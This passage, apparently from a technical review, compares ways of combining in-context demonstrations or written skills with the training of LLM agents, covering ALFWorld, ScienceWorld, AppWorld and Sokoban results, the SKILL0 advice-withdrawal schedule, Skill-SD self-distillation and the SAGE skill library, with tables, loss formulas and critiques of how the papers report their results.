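In the AppWorld comparison, the agents that Chen and colleagues trained also had a fixed demonstration in their prompts. LOOP's score therefore reflects training plus one demonstration, and the comparison does not show how demonstrations perform against having none. Neither group tried replacing a trained agent's fixed demonstration with selected ones.

### Showing examples to an agent that is already trained

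Ferraz and colleagues tried this combination on ALFWorld and the science simulation ScienceWorld. They fine-tuned models on expert solutions to the easier kinds of task and held back the harder kinds. An agent might learn to clean objects, for instance, and then have to heat one. At test time, a search could add two solved tasks of the relevant kind to the prompt. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

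| Agent | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with examples | 81.6 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 |
| Trained, no examples | 86.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Trained, examples added at the test | 89.0 | 70.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Trained and tested with examples | 84.9 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

On familiar ALFWorld tasks, adding examples to the prompt gave the trained agent only two more successes out of 73. On new kinds of task, examples raised its score by 49 points, but only to the level the untrained model reached with the same examples. Training improved on that level once Ferraz and colleagues also put examples in the training prompts, which brought 12 more successes out of 61. On ScienceWorld's new tasks, the gains from examples and training added up even without examples in the training prompts.

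Examples can also hurt an agent that trained without them. Adding them lowered the score of a long-context version of the same model from 98.6 to 82.2 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, perhaps because its prompts no longer looked like those in training.

If the same pattern holds on AppWorld, selected demonstrations would help the LOOP agent little on Test-N. They could help more on Test-C if the pool contained solved tasks from the unfamiliar apps. But the pattern comes from agents that learned by imitation, and the LOOP agent, which was trained with reinforcement learning, might respond differently.

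The benefit of this approach depends on having examples in the prompt. When Ferraz and colleagues left the pool of examples empty, a Ministral model trained with examples lost its advantage on the new ALFWorld tasks.

### Withdrawing the examples during training

Examples can also help during training and then disappear. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine:

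1. GPT-5.2 writes solutions to three questions, showing when to reason, search and answer.
2. These examples go into the prompt for every training rollout. The model attempts each question eight times and learns with GRPO.
3. After some training, the prompt keeps only two examples, and later none.
4. The finished model answers without examples.

A correct answer earns 80% of the reward and the right format earns 20%. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, and examples in the prompt should make this less common. If they raise the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 20%, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers rises from about 8% to 83%.

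On five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-3B with Ye and colleagues' method averaged 40.16% exact matches, compared with 37.26% for O²-Searcher, which uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Nearly all of this lead comes from one set of trivia questions, where the gap is 12.9 points. On the other four sets, the two methods averaged 32.1% and 31.7%. Ye and colleagues write that their method won on four of the five sets, but their table shows it winning on three. They also describe their search tool both as live Google results and as a keyword search, so the two methods may not have had equally good search results.

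The comparison shows that a model can learn to search without supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the examples were necessary, because Ye and colleagues report no run without them in the same setup.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, provide that missing test, although with written advice in place of worked examples. Their ALFWorld agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, starts with six files of advice, such as going straight to the sink with an object that has to be clean. Every ten training steps, they measure how much each file helps:

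$$\Delta_k = \text{success rate with file } k - \text{success rate without it}$$

Files that no longer help drop out, and a shrinking limit removes the rest. The table gives the limit at each stage of training:

| Files allowed | Tested with advice | Tested without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 6, 6, 6 (never withdrawn) | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 (never shown) | not reported | 78.9 |
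| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 6, 3, 0, with files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |

Showing an agent the advice and then withdrawing it beat never showing it by 9.0 points, so both steps seem to matter, and the benefit is now stored in the weights. An agent that always had the advice came to depend on it. When the advice was removed, that agent did worse than one that had never seen any, and its success on heating tasks fell from 95.2% to 25.8%.

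The schedule for withdrawing help during training affects results in ways that are hard to explain. Lu and colleagues' five-stage schedule did worse than showing no advice, although they argue that withdrawing advice in smaller steps should make training more stable. Ye and colleagues found something similar with Qwen2.5-7B. When they added a one-example stage between the two-example and no-example stages, the score on trivia questions fell from 75.4 to 20.8. The model had learned to stop early, finishing over 80% of questions within two rounds of searching. These comparisons appear to rest on single training runs, so a developer can't assume that a schedule will work on another task.

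It is also hard to tell during training whether the agent still needs the advice in its prompt. *SKILLC* (2026) points out that existing methods can measure whether such advice, called a skill, is useful on average, but not whether a particular success depended on it. Training may therefore reward an attempt that succeeded only because of the advice.

### Letting the prompted model teach the unprompted one

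Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-SD*, avoid this problem by never showing the advice to the agent that acts. They use distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. Here the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts:

1. The student, Qwen3-4B, attempts an AppWorld task several times with the ordinary prompt, and the unit tests score each attempt.
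2. Another language model summarises finished attempts as "skills", which describe what worked, what went wrong and a better sequence of steps. One skill warns against inventing the amount of an internet bill when the receipt is in the file system.
3. The teacher gets the task and one skill from earlier attempts at it. It doesn't act, but calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens.
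4. Training combines GRPO's update with a small push towards the teacher's probabilities. The teacher then receives the student's new weights.

For a token $y_t$, prompt $c$ and skill $S$, the difference between student and teacher is

$$\ell_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c, S, y_{<t})$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \rho_t\left(e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t\right)$$

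The sum runs over all $N$ tokens that the student wrote. The term in brackets has the same form as GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, but here the reference has read the skill. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ corrects the direction of the update, which becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\left[\rho_t\left(e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t\right)\right] = \rho_t\,\ell_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

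If the teacher gives a token twice the student's probability, $\ell_t$ is $-0.69$, and minimising the loss makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the term has no effect. When the student outputs a made-up bill amount, the term can use the teacher's probabilities to penalise those tokens specifically, which GRPO alone can't do.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld's 57 dev tasks and on 64 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable:

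| Training | AppWorld dev | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Teacher only, without rewards | 22.8 | 21.9 |
| GRPO with skills in the agent's own prompt | 42.1 | 20.3 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Skill-SD with a teacher that never changes | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Skill-SD | 64.9 | 62.5 |

Skill-SD beat both GRPO alone and distillation without rewards on both benchmarks, which suggests that the two methods add up. It solved eight more AppWorld tasks and seven more Sokoban levels than GRPO. The AppWorld lead may be slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues also used the dev tasks to compare values of $\lambda$. With a fixed teacher, Skill-SD did no better than GRPO, so the gain also depended on updating the teacher. The version without rewards had a fixed teacher too, so its low score may understate what distillation can do alone.

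Training the agent with the skills in its own prompt gave the highest training score on AppWorld, but a lower test score than GRPO when the skills were removed. The evidence that the agent came to depend on the skills is strong on Sokoban and weaker on AppWorld, where the two agents' scores differ by five tasks and they passed almost the same share of unit tests (76.1% and 76.3%).

Training also collapsed midway when the teacher, with the skill in its prompt, generated the attempts that the student learned from. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between what the teacher writes and what the student would write. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 instead of 0.001, which pushed the student harder towards the teacher, the agent stopped improving and training became unstable. They interpret this as a loss of exploration. They also avoid using complete trajectories as skills, arguing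 that a single solution would steer the student away from other valid ones, though they didn't test that choice.

Skill-SD removes the skills from the prompt at deployment but keeps AppWorld's fixed demonstration. It therefore moves the lessons from practice into the weights, but does not show that the agent can work without examples.

Later methods use the teacher more selectively. According to *ToolOPD* (2026), SDAR weakens the teacher's signal where its rejection of a token seems unreliable. AgentOPSD uses the gaps between teacher and student to estimate which turns mattered most.

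### Training an agent to keep a library

SAGE keeps the help in the prompt and trains the agent to create and use it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, define a skill as a Python function that the agent writes while solving a task. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,129 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained it as follows:

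1. The agent attempts one variant of an AppWorld scenario with an empty library. It writes functions, such as one that finds contacts by relationship, and saves those that run without errors.
2. It attempts another variant with these functions in its prompt.
3. Both attempts earn the usual reward for passing tests, plus a bonus if a saved function contributed to success.
4. The model learns from these rewards with GRPO, but without the division by the standard deviation.

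Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the ordinary rewards, and let $u$ be 1 if the second attempt uses a function from the first and 0 otherwise. The total rewards are

$$R_1 = r_1 + u\,\mathbf{1}[r_1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r_2 = 1], \qquad R_2 = r_2 + u\,\mathbf{1}[r_2 = 1]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A function earns its author a bonus only if both attempts succeed. In one example, the agent had to text the user's parents and siblings who lacked a Venmo account. It wrote five functions, then completed a similar request about siblings and roommates by calling all five.

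| Agent on Test-N | TGC | SGC | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with library | 30.7 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| Untrained, library kept empty | 34.7 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 3,704 |
| GRPO, no library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Claude's trajectories, then GRPO, no library | 66.1 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, library kept empty | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

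The library lowered the untrained model's TGC by 4.0 points, so the agent had to learn to use it. After SAGE training, the library helped the agent complete only one more task (TGC) but about three more scenarios (SGC), and it saved four steps per task. Most of the trained agent's ability is therefore in its weights, and the library mainly helps it repeat a success on similar tasks.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the agent trained with SAGE writes 59% fewer tokens than the one trained with GRPO. But the agent that imitated Claude before GRPO wrote even fewer, so the saving probably comes from the imitation. TGC was only 40.7 when the model had no preparation before SAGE, compared with 66.5 when it was prepared with its own solutions and 68.3 when it was prepared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

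The main results also rely on scenario labels, which mark requests as variants of the same task. Real users' requests have no such labels. Matching requests by their wording worked equally well, at 72.0 TGC, but AppWorld's variants are worded almost identically. When the system searched for functions that seemed relevant to the request, TGC fell to 66.3, 5.1 points below the score with an empty library, so a trained agent can lose more from unsuitable help than it gains from good help.

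A high score doesn't require any of these combinations. The CANOPY agent, which Pu and colleagues trained without a skill library or supervised fine-tuning, scored higher than SAGE. SAGE and Skill-SD beat much weaker GRPO agents, and training those agents with more rollouts might have produced some of the same gains.
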